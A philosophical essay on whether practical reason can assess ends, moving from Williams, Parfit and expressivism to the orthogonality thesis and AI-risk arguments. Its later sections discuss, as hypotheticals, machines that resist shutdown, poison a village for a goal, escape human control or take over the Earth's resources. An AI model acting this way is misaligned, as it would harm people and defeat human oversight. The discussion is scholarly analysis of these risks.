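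A route that relies on a false belief is not sound. Williams's example is a man who mistakes petrol for gin and wants to drink it with tonic. Williams says the man has no reason to drink it, although if he did, we could explain his action by giving his reason, just as we could if his belief were true. Claims about people's reasons also concern what they could conclude by deliberating well. Correcting the man's belief would remove his desire to drink what is in the bottle, but not his desire for gin. People can also have reasons they don't know about, so if there is gin in the cupboard behind him, he may have a reason to open the cupboard.

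Hume could accept most of this, since he thought that correcting a belief usually removes the passion that rests on it. But Williams also counts other kinds of thinking as deliberation, such as finding an order in which to pursue several ends so that they fit together, deciding which of two conflicting ends matters more, and imagining more fully what one wants. Suppose Mara wants to move to the island for good and has no false beliefs about the winters there. When she imagines an evening in February, with no ferry for the fourth day running and her brother asleep by nine, she no longer wants to go. A follower of Hume could say that a livelier idea has caused a different passion and that no reasoning took place. Williams counts her imagining as part of practical reasoning, which he thinks has no fixed boundary with "inspiration and conversion".

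Williams is therefore not an instrumentalist about deliberation. He says we can define kinds of rationality that involve more than means and ends, but none that is independent of a person's existing motives.

Williams illustrates this limit with Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his present motives would lead him to enlist. If his family still say he has a reason to, they mean an "external" reason, one that does not depend on his motives. Williams thinks such claims are false or confused. Owen would gain a new motive if he came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist. But this would support his family's claim only if he gained the motive by deliberating correctly, and not just because a stirring speech had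 moved him, and he has no motive from which correct deliberation could lead him there. His family may call him inconsiderate or selfish, but Williams calls the suggestion that he is irrational "bluff".

Opponents can reply that recognising a reason may produce a new motive that doesn't depend on an existing one. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, some of them think we must assume a basic disposition to respond to reasons to explain how people form beliefs, and that this disposition could also explain new motives. Williams anticipates a similar reply and answers that it only postpones the problem, because we still need to know what Owen believes when he believes that he has a reason. Williams thinks Owen would have to believe that correct deliberation would motivate him, which is the claim in dispute. This is a good answer to anyone who defines reasons by what deliberation would produce,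 but a realist may say that we can't define reasons in other terms.

Williams's broad account of deliberation also makes his limit hard to apply. If imagining one evening can make the island lose its appeal for Mara, we can't easily be sure that no amount of imagining would make Owen feel moved by his family's history. Williams accepts that it is often unclear what someone could reach by deliberating, and thinks a theory of practical reasoning should preserve this unclarity.

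### What would a good evening be?

Mara has promised her brother a good evening. She can't look for means yet, because a good evening might be dinner with his friends, a walk and a game of chess, or sitting by the fire and saying little. She also can't assign utilities to these outcomes until she has some idea of what would make an evening good. Wallace and Kiesewetter observe that many of our basic aims are like this. For example, someone may want to have a successful career or be a loyal friend, but have only a vague idea of what that involves.

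Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what is "toward" our ends, not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai took the opposite view in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962), and Sylvan reads both Kolnai and Williams as holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Williams credits Kolnai with the point that discovering a causal means is not in itself practical reasoning. When Mara learns that the ferry goes to the island, for example, she has so far learned only a fact about the ferry.

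Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, reads Aristotle as allowing deliberation about ends. Some things are "toward" an end because they cause it, as a cloak keeps someone warm or a drug relieves pain. Others are toward an end because they count in themselves as achieving it, wholly or in part, as a walk might be part of a good evening. Wiggins thinks Aristotle regarded finding and specifying the end as partly an intellectual problem.

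Mara is choosing between two different ends when she chooses between a quiet walk and a dinner for eight, because she has no standard that determines what belongs to a good evening. If she simply wanted her brother to enjoy himself as much as possible, she would have a standard and could look for whatever met it. An instrumentalist may reply that she is only choosing a constitutive means, and that a walk is a means to a good evening just as playing one measure is a means to playing a sonata. But a measure counts as part of the sonata because the score includes it, and nothing similar makes the walk part of a good evening before Mara decides what a good evening is.

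The instrumentalist could answer that Mara must have had some standard all along, or she would have had no way to choose. This answer has some merit. Suppose the walk and the chess go exactly as she planned, and she still feels it wasn't a good evening. She seems to be comparing it with something she left out of her plan. But she may not know what that was until she has thought about it, and this thinking is not a search for means to an end already clear to her.

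Showing that people fill in their ends does not show that they can do so rationally. Richardson, who calls this activity "specification", admits that without an account of how it can be rational, the claim that we deliberate about ends might be a merely verbal victory. In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he argues that a deliberator can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily by looking for what fits best with all her ends. Mara, for example, also wants to talk about what to do with their father's house, and knows that her brother hates discussing family matters in company. This favours the walk over the dinner.

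A Humean can accept this, because Mara is still relying on ends she already has. But he has to give up the idea that all of an agent's ends are definite before she starts to deliberate.

Some scholars take literally Aristotle's claim that we do not deliberate about ends. According to Callard, he agreed with Hume that nobody can reason about the end, because it must be held fixed throughout deliberation. Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, argues that for Aristotle we deliberate only about what is in our power, and that our ends are not in our power because nature gives them to us. This reading does not settle whether practical reason is confined to choosing means, because Mara can hold fixed the end of giving her brother a good evening while she decides what a good evening would be. Cammack accepts that people can reflect on how to specify an end, even if Aristotle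 would not have called this deliberation.

### Smith on unified desires

Someone might also adopt an end because it fits with their other ends, even if it serves none of them. In 1994 Michael Smith proposed that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and he thought fully rational people would have coherent and unified desires. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, presents this as developing Williams's account of deliberation.

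Suppose Mara wants to help a sick friend, a neighbour with a broken hip, and an ill colleague, and wants each of these things for its own sake. A general desire to help people who are ill would make sense of all three desires, much as a general law makes sense of several observations. If she adopts it, she will also want to help a seasick stranger she had previously ignored. The general desire isn't a means to helping her friend, because she doesn't need it to do that. She would have reasoned from desires she already had to a new final end.

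This goes well beyond transitivity, which only forbids certain patterns of preference. Mara's three separate desires were consistent, so a Humean who follows Smith has to say that one consistent set of desires can be more rational than another.

It is also unclear why unity should make Mara care about more people. She could simplify her desires just as well by no longer caring about her neighbour and her colleague. If she should not do this because their illnesses matter as much as her friend's, the reason concerns what is worth caring about, not unity.

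A miser raises a similar problem. He wants money for its own sake and everything else only as a way of getting or keeping it, so his desires may be more unified than Mara's. Smith held that there are reasons for action only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. But it is hard to see how greater coherence would lead the miser and Mara to the same desires. If we insist that a fully coherent miser would care about other people, we seem to be building that concern into the meaning of "coherent". Wallace and Kiesewetter report a general objection of this kind from Alex Worsnip, who argues that philosophers who derive reasons from what an ideally coherent person would want have trouble avoiding revisionary conclusions about our reasons without quietly assuming what matters.

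Unity may not always be an ideal, either. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that ambivalence, which they understand as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate. Mara might want her brother to keep their father's house, because they grew up there, and also want him not to keep it, because he can't afford the repairs. Her desires would be more unified if she stopped caring about the house or about his finances, but both seem worth caring about.

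### Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some desires are irrational in themselves. In *The Best Objection to the Self-Interest Theory*, he describes a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he does mind what is happening to him. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is just a calendar convention. He isn't doing penance or trying to toughen himself, either of which might make sense of preferring the worse pain. According to Parfit, he is irrational because the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

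The man's beliefs are already true, so correcting them would not change his preference. Perhaps he would start to dread the operation if he thought about it clearly and imagined it vividly enough. Parfit considers a similar reply, that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a desire. If this is true by definition, whoever chose the definition has already decided that the desire is irrational. If it is a prediction, it may be false. Even if it is true, a complete theory of rationality should explain what would be wrong with the desire if someone had it.

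Richard Chappell, in *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), appeals to coherence to explain what is wrong with the man's indifference. He calls it ad hoc because it fails to treat like cases alike, and says that a more coherent set of desires would not include it. But the man does treat all Tuesdays alike, and his rule is simple. Anyone who calls pain on Tuesday and pain on Wednesday *like* cases is judging that the day of the week is not worth caring about. A Humean who makes that judgment has given up the view that no preference is irrational in itself.

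Parfit thinks a desire can be strange without being irrational. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk, but none of them is making a mistake. He even approves of a whim that Thomas Nagel imagined, wanting there to be parsley on the moon. His clearest examples of irrationality are attitudes to pains and pleasures that draw an arbitrary line. One man cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next year, and half as much about anything later. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Another man gives generously to disaster victims who live within a mile of his home, but won't help those who live a quarter of a mile further away.

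These men are imaginary, but many people care less about pain the further off it is, and it is harder to say what is wrong with that. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), Parfit discusses Proximus, who knowingly postpones pains even though this makes them worse. The obvious criticism is that a pain hurts no less because it comes later. People who think it rational to care most about their own pain cannot rely on this criticism, since a pain also hurts no less because it is someone else's. Wallace and Kiesewetter raise the related question of why, if people should take their own future desires into account, they should not also take other people's desires into account.

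Most of us also care about timing in another way. Suppose you wake up in hospital and can't remember whether you had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Parfit thinks most people would hope they had already had the ten hours, because then the pain would be over. If this preference isn't irrational, timing can sometimes matter, so we can't criticise the man who ignores Tuesdays merely by saying that it never does. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, says it is surprisingly hard to justify the common view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not. Still, we may reasonably be more confident that there is something wrong with ignoring Tuesdays than we are of any principle that would explain it.

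Sharon Street thinks we should be less confident. Chappell sets out her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). If the man starts to care about his pain at midnight, when Tuesday begins, his aims conflict, because on Monday he arranges an agony that he will try to escape on Tuesday. Street therefore considers another man, Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Perhaps because of a quirk of evolution, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk distancing himself from the pain of hot coals. He stays calm throughout the operation and doesn't regret it afterwards. Indy is strange, but he seems less obviously irrational than the first man.

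Chappell objects that Indy may not care about Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference may therefore depend on how the pain feels, not on what day it is. Chappell suggests testing this by offering him two options:

- On Tuesday, a machine gives him the experience of intense suffering, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he does not become detached.
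- On Wednesday, the machine gives him the experience of moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as the man Parfit described.

I think Chappell is right that Indy seems reasonable mainly because his Tuesdays are less unpleasant than they first appear. But this does not prove that someone who would choose the machine on Tuesday is irrational. Chappell says only that such a person intuitively seems irrational. Street could reply that this person makes no mistake by their own standards, and that there are no other standards by which to judge their ends.

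### Whether reason can judge what is neither true nor false

Hume's argument that reason cannot judge ends assumes that reason judges only what is true or false. Humeans who think that people are irrational if they don't take the means to their ends have already given up this assumption. Parfit also rejects it. He says that a desire can be irrational by involving a false belief but also, more simply, by giving the person no reason to act.

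The judgment that the man's preference for Tuesday is irrational might be true, as realists think, even though the preference itself is not false. Similarly, it may be true that a chess move is bad, even though no chess move is true or false.

Expressivists disagree with realists about such judgments, but they can still criticise ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1990 that calling an action rational expresses one's acceptance of a system of norms that permits it, and calling it irrational expresses one's acceptance of a system that forbids it. People rarely have a complete system of norms in mind, so Gibbard refines this first approximation by describing a judgment in terms of the combinations of facts and norms it rules out.

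Suppose Mara judges that it is rational for her to go to the island. Her judgment rules out the combination of these two:

- *Fact:* If she goes, her sick friend will be alone.
- *Norm:* Never leave a sick friend alone.

She can accept the norm if she believes that someone else will be with her friend, or she can reject the norm and accept that her friend will be alone. But if she accepts both the norm and that her friend will be alone, she can't consistently keep thinking that it is rational to go, and she may give up her end as a result. This isn't wishful thinking unless she decides that her friend has company just because she wants to catch the ferry.

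Gibbard applies norms to feelings as well as actions. For example, he explains blame in terms of whether it would be rational for the person who did something to feel guilty and for others to resent it. Similarly, someone could accept a norm against caring less about a pain because it will come on a Tuesday. In 2003 Gibbard revised his account so that normative judgments express plans for what to do in various circumstances. Calling someone who cares less about Tuesday pains irrational would then be something like planning not to choose as they do if one is ever in their position.

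The philosopher Simon Blackburn holds a related view, quasi-realism, and tries to show that expressivists are entitled to speak much as realists do. They can say that it is *true* that the man's preference is irrational, because on this view calling a judgment true just repeats the judgment. They can also admit that their own judgments might be mistaken. Beddor's *Noncognitivism and Epistemic Evaluations* explains that when Blackburn calls someone's belief immune to defeat, he means that no improvement in her position would undermine it, and that he gives an expressivist account of "improvement" too. Mara can therefore ask whether she would still think the trip worthwhile if she were less tired or knew her brother better. She uses her other attitudes to decide which of these changes would be improvements.

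On these accounts, instrumentalism is itself a norm that people can accept or reject. People who say that the only irrationality is failing to take the means to one's ends are accepting norms that forbid only such failures. They may have grounds for this, but expressivism doesn't provide them. An expressivist could consistently accept norms that also forbid being indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, or preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. So even if ends and judgments about them are both non-cognitive, it doesn't follow that ends can't be assessed as rational or irrational.

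A realist may complain that this is not criticism by reason. The man who ignores Tuesdays may accept norms that permit his preference. Both sides are then expressing their attitudes, and calling him irrational seems to be just an emphatic way of disapproving of him. Williams's charge of bluff would apply to us as much as to Owen's family.

The expressivist can answer that she doesn't think her disapproval makes the man's preference irrational. She accepts a norm that applies to him whether or not he or anyone else accepts it, and that would apply to her even if she came to reject it. She expresses this attitude when she says that ignoring Tuesdays would be irrational even if everyone approved of it. The realist will object that this is still only an attitude. But calling a belief irrational is a normative judgment too. If expressivism is also true of judgments about beliefs, then either criticism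 by reason can consist in expressing norms one accepts, or nobody ever criticises a belief by reason.

This reply creates a problem for expressivists, because they usually begin by contrasting practical thought with genuinely cognitive thought, such as reasoning about what to believe. Wallace and Kiesewetter doubt that this contrast holds, since reasoning about beliefs is also normative.

Beddor raises a further difficulty for non-cognitivists, who think moral beliefs are much like desires. Someone's belief that stealing is wrong can be knowledge, but her thirst can't. Beddor is willing to grant that non-cognitivists can explain how a moral belief meets the conditions for knowledge, but they also have to explain why thirst doesn't. The same problem arises for the belief that someone's end is irrational. He suggests that moral beliefs play the same role in our thinking as other beliefs, even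 though they are fully grounded in desire-like states. We treat them as true when we reason about what to do, whereas a desire disposes us to *make* something true. If the same holds for judgments about rationality, we can reason from them and not just express them.

The realist can make the stronger claim that the man who ignores pain on Tuesdays is wrong about a fact that does not depend on anyone's norms. But Wallace and Kiesewetter note that realists have more trouble than expressivists explaining how practical reasoning leads to intentions, and the man could accept that fact and still choose the operation on Tuesday. Whichever view is right, anyone who tried to argue him out of his preference would have to describe the operation, ask him what he thinks is special about Tuesdays, and appeal to his concern about pain on every other day.

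## Intelligence defined as skill at means: the orthogonality thesis

Arguing with the man who ignores pain on Tuesdays is worthwhile only if argument can affect his ends. Computer scientists often design machines whose ends no argument could affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* suggests thinking of AI systems as decision-machines, perhaps as implementations of rational choice. In the simplest design, someone gives the machine its end, and the machine works out only how to achieve it.

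### An agent with a fixed goal

Such a machine has three parts:

- a utility function
- beliefs, in the form of probabilities, about what each available action would lead to
- a procedure that finds the action with the highest expected utility

Suppose Mara leaves her travel plans to a program of this kind. Its designers have given it her original utilities, including 0.6 for arriving wet. The program reads the forecast, checks how often the ferry has run in similar weather, and chooses the rowing boat. If it then learns that the boat leaks badly, it lowers its estimate of the probability of getting across in it and switches to the ferry. It might also find an option nobody had mentioned, such as a fishing boat that takes passengers.

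All the program's reasoning goes into its probabilities and its search for options. It uses 0.6 in every calculation, but nothing it learns could count for or against that number. Evidence can show that the boat leaks because "the boat leaks" is true or false, whereas 0.6 isn't something the program believes. If the designers had typed 0.4, the program would have calculated just as well and taken the ferry. If we asked it whether 0.4 would be better, it could only compare the results of using each number, and it would have to score those results with 0.6.

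The mathematics does not require machines to be designed this way. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, report a remark by Vassend that nothing in formal decision theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities while keeping its probabilities fixed. The model assumes instrumentalism about deliberation, the view that all deliberation is about means. The model is also much narrower than Williams's account of deliberation, because the program can't work out what would make an evening good, or lose interest in the island by imagining February there.

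### Bostrom's thesis and its debt to Hume

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the separation between goals and reasoning to all possible agents. He claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and final goals can be pictured as two axes at right angles, with nearly every point on the graph representing a possible agent. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

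The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system whose goal is to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is logically possible. Bostrom does not say that it would be easy to give a machine any goal we choose.

By "intelligence" Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think it requires more than this skill. Parfit, for example, thinks that the man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on this, since the man could still plan his week very well and would then count as intelligent.

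Hume provides a supporting argument. Someone might object that any sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, such as that suffering is bad, and that these beliefs would motivate it. If Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone, this objection fails. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and gives three ways this might happen:

- An agent might have other desires strong enough to override anything its beliefs moved it to do.
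- An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponded to beliefs or desires, but which still pursued a goal effectively.

He takes a similar view of objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. An agent might lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them fully and still be excellent at choosing means.

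So Bostrom borrows only Hume's claim about motivation, and can do without even that. He doesn't use the argument that ends are exempt from criticism because they are neither true nor false. He relies more on his definition of intelligence, but it can't establish the thesis alone. Under this definition, a machine counts as intelligent if it is good enough at making paperclips, but it doesn't follow that a machine with this goal could ever become that good. We can define height without mentioning weight, but a healthy man two metres tall could not weigh a kilogram. Similarly, perhaps nothing could become a good planner without being curious, or without caring about something besides paperclips. To rule this out, we need an argument about which agents could exist.

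### Armstrong's constructible agents

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong offers several arguments for the orthogonality thesis. He first narrows the thesis, which he thinks is false if taken literally. No agent could function intelligently if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. He also sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other final goal.

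For machines like Mara's travel program, Armstrong considers this trivially true, because the designers could replace the utility function and leave everything else alone. It is less obvious when a utility function only describes an agent's preferences. Mara's own preferences may be orderly enough for us to assign her utilities, but her head contains no list of numbers that anyone could replace. Neural networks and evolved programs may be like her in this way, so Armstrong looks for arguments that cover them too.

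His most persuasive argument uses what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different decisions. Suppose we attached one to a machine of ordinary human intelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips. The machine could use the Oracle to find out how many paperclips each course of action would produce, and choose the one that would produce the most. Together, they would pursue that goal with superhuman skill. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must think that nobody could build an Oracle, or at least not one that would serve this goal.

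The argument is strong because the Oracle's answers are true or false, and the number of paperclips a plan would produce doesn't depend on whether anyone wants them. An opponent could reply that an Oracle needs ends of its own to decide which of countless facts are worth investigating, and that these ends might lead it to refuse some questions. Armstrong would then have to show that superhuman prediction doesn't require ends of that kind.

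Another of Armstrong's arguments starts from the fact that people will work hard at almost anything with a gun to their heads. The gun changes what they try to do but doesn't make them less intelligent. He suggests combining the gunman and the worker in one machine. One part does the planning and has its own survival as its main goal. A second part, which need not be clever, measures progress towards the goal assigned to the machine and erases the planner if it makes no progress.

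The machine would pass Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, which is whether an agent achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. But the part that plans wants only to survive, so it is doubtful that the machine has paperclips as a final end. This doubt hardly matters for predicting what the machine will do, but it does matter for deciding whether a single mind could think hard about a pointless end and still want it.

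Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it. He also points out that an opponent has to believe there is some goal for which a whole society would fail to design an efficient program that pursued it, even with vast resources, a million years and a powerful motive, such as a threat to destroy everyone if they failed. That is hard to believe of a goal as simple as making paperclips.

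Existing agents are often less rigid than those in the fixed-goal model. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people mostly set the goals of current AI agents from outside, but agency doesn't require this. Humans and other natural agents change their final goals as well as their plans, and agents with built-in responses are less able to adapt to new circumstances. This is a good reason not to treat the model as an account of what agency is, but it doesn't refute a claim about which agents are possible, since some inflexible agents might still be very skilled.

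### What can exist and what there is reason to do

People easily confuse this descriptive claim with a normative one, that no reason counts against any agent's final goals. Suppose a machine that is counting the sand on Boracay poisons a village so that nobody will disturb the beach. The descriptive claim implies that a machine could be brilliant at pursuing this goal and care about nothing else, while the normative claim implies that it also has no reason to care about anything else.

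A moral realist can accept the descriptive claim and deny the normative one. She can say that there are overwhelming reasons not to poison the village, whatever the machine's goals are, and that the machine will not respond to them. She can say the same of the madman who wants a nuclear war. Reasons against an end don't imply that anyone who pursues it will do so badly.

One could also deny the descriptive claim and accept the normative one. Someone might think that there is no reason not to spend eternity counting sand, but that any mind capable of sophisticated planning would get bored. The two claims therefore need separate arguments. When Müller and Cannon explain the orthogonality thesis, they add that "any goal is as good as any other". That claim does not follow from what Bostrom says, and he deliberately leaves the question open in his remarks about Parfit.

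### Two meanings of "intelligence"?

The orthogonality thesis is best known for its part in an argument that AI threatens human existence. Müller and Cannon set out the argument roughly like this:

1. We can realistically expect superintelligent AI, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI might bring about the end of humanity.

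They object that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, because a superintelligence greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. If the premises are about different things, the conclusion doesn't follow.

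Müller and Cannon also argue that we can't fix this by choosing one meaning of "intelligence". If we choose general intelligence, the premise about goals becomes doubtful, because people sometimes reflect on their goals and change them on ethical grounds, and a machine that surpassed people in every domain should be able to do so too. Choosing instrumental intelligence makes the premise about control doubtful instead. Programs already play chess and Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A Go program could become dangerous if it realised that it could not win if someone turned it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But if it could think of all that, why couldn't it also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go?

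They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep rethinking what the problem is. The general may even decide to lose a battle to win the war, but she is then still choosing a means to a fixed end. Their example of an adult playing chess with a child is more helpful, because the adult reconsiders what she is trying to achieve. She may decide that the point of playing is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

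Calling a machine "general" could mean that it chooses means well in many domains, or that it also reflects well on its ends. The premise about control seems to need only skill in many domains. If a machine could outwit people at business, software and persuasion, they might be unable to control it, whatever it thought about its goals. So "intelligence" can mean the same thing in both premises, provided that an agent can have such broad skill without revising its ends.

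Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, thinks practical reason can be confined to choosing means, and sees no need to recognise any intelligence that isn't instrumental. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. But it would need a standard to decide whether another goal was better, and its only standard is its present goal. By that standard, keeping the present goal will usually be the better choice.

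Häggström also answers the question about the Go program by distinguishing two senses in which a thought may be accessible to an agent. In the weaker sense, the agent can consider whether the thought is true. In the stronger sense, it can conclude that the thought *is* true. More intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the stronger sense, as with the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts includes "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal". For a program that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Häggström concludes that the program would reject the thought because it is false on that meaning.

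Since this might look like a trick with the word "utility", Häggström tries meanings that do not depend on the program's goal. Utility might mean, for example, the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The program could easily see that killing everyone would reduce that total and still not care.

Moral realism might help, but not by itself. Häggström thinks three things would have to be true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that knows it will act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but accepts that if it were true, most of his reasoning would fail.

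Häggström also admits to some circularity in an earlier answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why a machine that maximises paperclips couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström replied that if it switched, its goal had never been just to maximise paperclips, and must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This resembles the doctrine that preferring something just is choosing it. If we redescribe an agent's original goal whenever the agent changes course, nothing it does could show that it had revised a final goal.

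In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the orthogonality thesis without redescribing anyone's goals. He points out that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and give the best answers to questions about what it ought to do, and still want only paperclips.

Moral internalism seems to close this gap. In its strong form, it is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. But internalists usually admit that there could be professors of moral philosophy who are completely unmoved by morality. They just deny that these professors make genuine moral judgments. If a machine told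 us that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting". An internalist who expects intelligent machines to behave well has to show that intelligence brings sincere moral judgment and not just accurate talk about morality.

Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally might depend on each other. If so, highly intelligent systems would tend to acquire both capacities, and removing the moral one might damage the other. Dung again replies that moral ability isn't moral motivation, but the reply is less convincing here, because responding to someone's pain in the right way may include being moved by it. If it does, whether a system can have one capacity without the other depends on how minds learn,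 and distinguishing understanding from motivation doesn't settle it.

Dung says that to refute the thesis, a critic has to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He finds some evidence against such a requirement in reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to maximize a numerical reward. They can choose almost any rule for giving rewards, and a system can become skilled even when its reward makes little sense. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to move endlessly in circles because this collected points.

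This evidence shows less about goals than about rewards. Dung uses a thin notion of a goal, on which describing a system's goals is a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. Given that notion, Dung thinks the reward seems to determine the final goal. Someone with a richer notion might doubt that a system moving in circles wants anything. Dung also leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever reward it was trained on.

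### Machines that reason about ends

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the "standard model" of AI, in which we build machines to pursue objectives that we specify, is fundamentally flawed. Like King Midas, people who specify a machine's objectives are liable to get what they ask for and regret it. Russell would prefer machines that pursue *our* objectives and remain uncertain what these are. Such machines would have an incentive to ask us before acting and to let us switch them off.

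In their extended conference abstract *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) welcome Russell's proposal but don't think it goes far enough. His machines would try to find out what people want, and people sometimes want things that are bad or pointless. Wright and Sparks propose that machines also reason about which ends are good and respond to reasons for adopting them. They would not call a machine really intelligent, however efficient, if it failed to do what there was good reason to do.

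A companion paper, Sparks and Wright (2023) in *Human-centered AI*, considers how such a machine might assist Ebenezer, who is so obsessed with money that he neglects his relationships and everything else. An assistant using the economists' model of rationality would check that this was really what he preferred, and then help him get richer. An assistant using a model based on Aristotle would assume that he was seeking what was good for him, which is the right amount of money, handled in a way that left room for the rest of a good life.

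Sparks and Wright recognise that this sounds paternalistic. They reply that the machine would have to learn about the human good from humans, who know things about it that a machine could not find out otherwise. They admit that this does not fully answer the worry. An assistant with a thinner view of the good might be enough, such as one that deferred to people except when their decisions would harm others. They also admit that nobody has yet developed the formal tools to build the Aristotelian assistant.

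These proposals conflict with Bostrom's definition of intelligence, but not with the possibility of the agents he describes. Nobody would need to design a machine that adopts good ends if every skilled machine did so on its own. Wright and Sparks would have to show how a machine could reason about its ends without just having another fixed goal. Suppose designers tell a machine to do whatever there is most reason to do, and train it on examples of good judgment. In the fixed-goal model, this instruction becomes the utility function, and the machine thinks about ends only by forming beliefs about what the instruction requires. That might work well in practice, but a machine that learned from examples could also learn the wrong lesson. Sparks and Wright mention this risk for a machine that imitates models of virtue, since its programmers might choose too few models or the wrong ones.

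Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026) departs further from the fixed-goal model. Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't have them either. Instead, people act rationally by fitting their actions to practices, such as mathematics or friendship, which have their own standards of excellence. A mathematician tries to do good mathematics, rather than to bring about as much of it as possible by whatever means will work. Doing good mathematics tends to lead to more of it, because other people build on it. Grietzer sums up this way of acting as "promote x x-ingly".

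He also proposes a decision rule for agents who value a quality such as kindness. An action's utility is the sum of two scores. One depends on how kind the action is, and the other on how much kindness the agent can expect to show later if she takes it. Both scores have upper limits, and the limit is lower for future kindness. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3:

| Action | Kindness of the action | Future kindness | Total |
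|---|---|---|---|
| A kind act with ordinary results | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| A slightly less kind act that makes much more kindness possible | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| A cruel act that makes a vast amount of kindness possible | 1 | 3 | 4 |

An agent who simply maximised kindness over time would choose a cruel act if it led to enough kindness later. Under Grietzer's rule, no amount of future kindness could make that act the best choice, though being slightly less kind now may be worthwhile.

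The rule assigns utilities, and Grietzer accepts that we can describe his agents as maximising expected utility if we allow an unnatural-looking utility function. But he denies that they deliberate by evaluating outcomes separately from the actions that lead to them. As with Mara, a utility function can describe what such an agent prefers without being a part of the agent that someone could replace. Grietzer also says that single-minded optimisers may well be a natural type of agent, so his essay doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, despite its title.

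To show that rational people have no goals, he would have to explain cases like Mara's. She wants to be on the island tonight, and that seems enough to explain why booking the ferry makes sense. Even if visiting her brother is part of being a good sister, and being a good sister is a practice, she still has to choose a way of getting there.

For machines, Grietzer would have to show that practices have limits that rule out dangerous actions. An AI mathematician is presumably doing mathematics when it searches for new papers, but it may not be when it takes over the Earth's resources for computing power. Grietzer thinks mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude such a takeover, but he admits the question is complex, so he adds that agents should pursue every practice kindly, honestly and peacefully. A commenter on *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, the Substack version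 of his essay, asks what excellence would be for a machine and why we should expect it to match human virtues.

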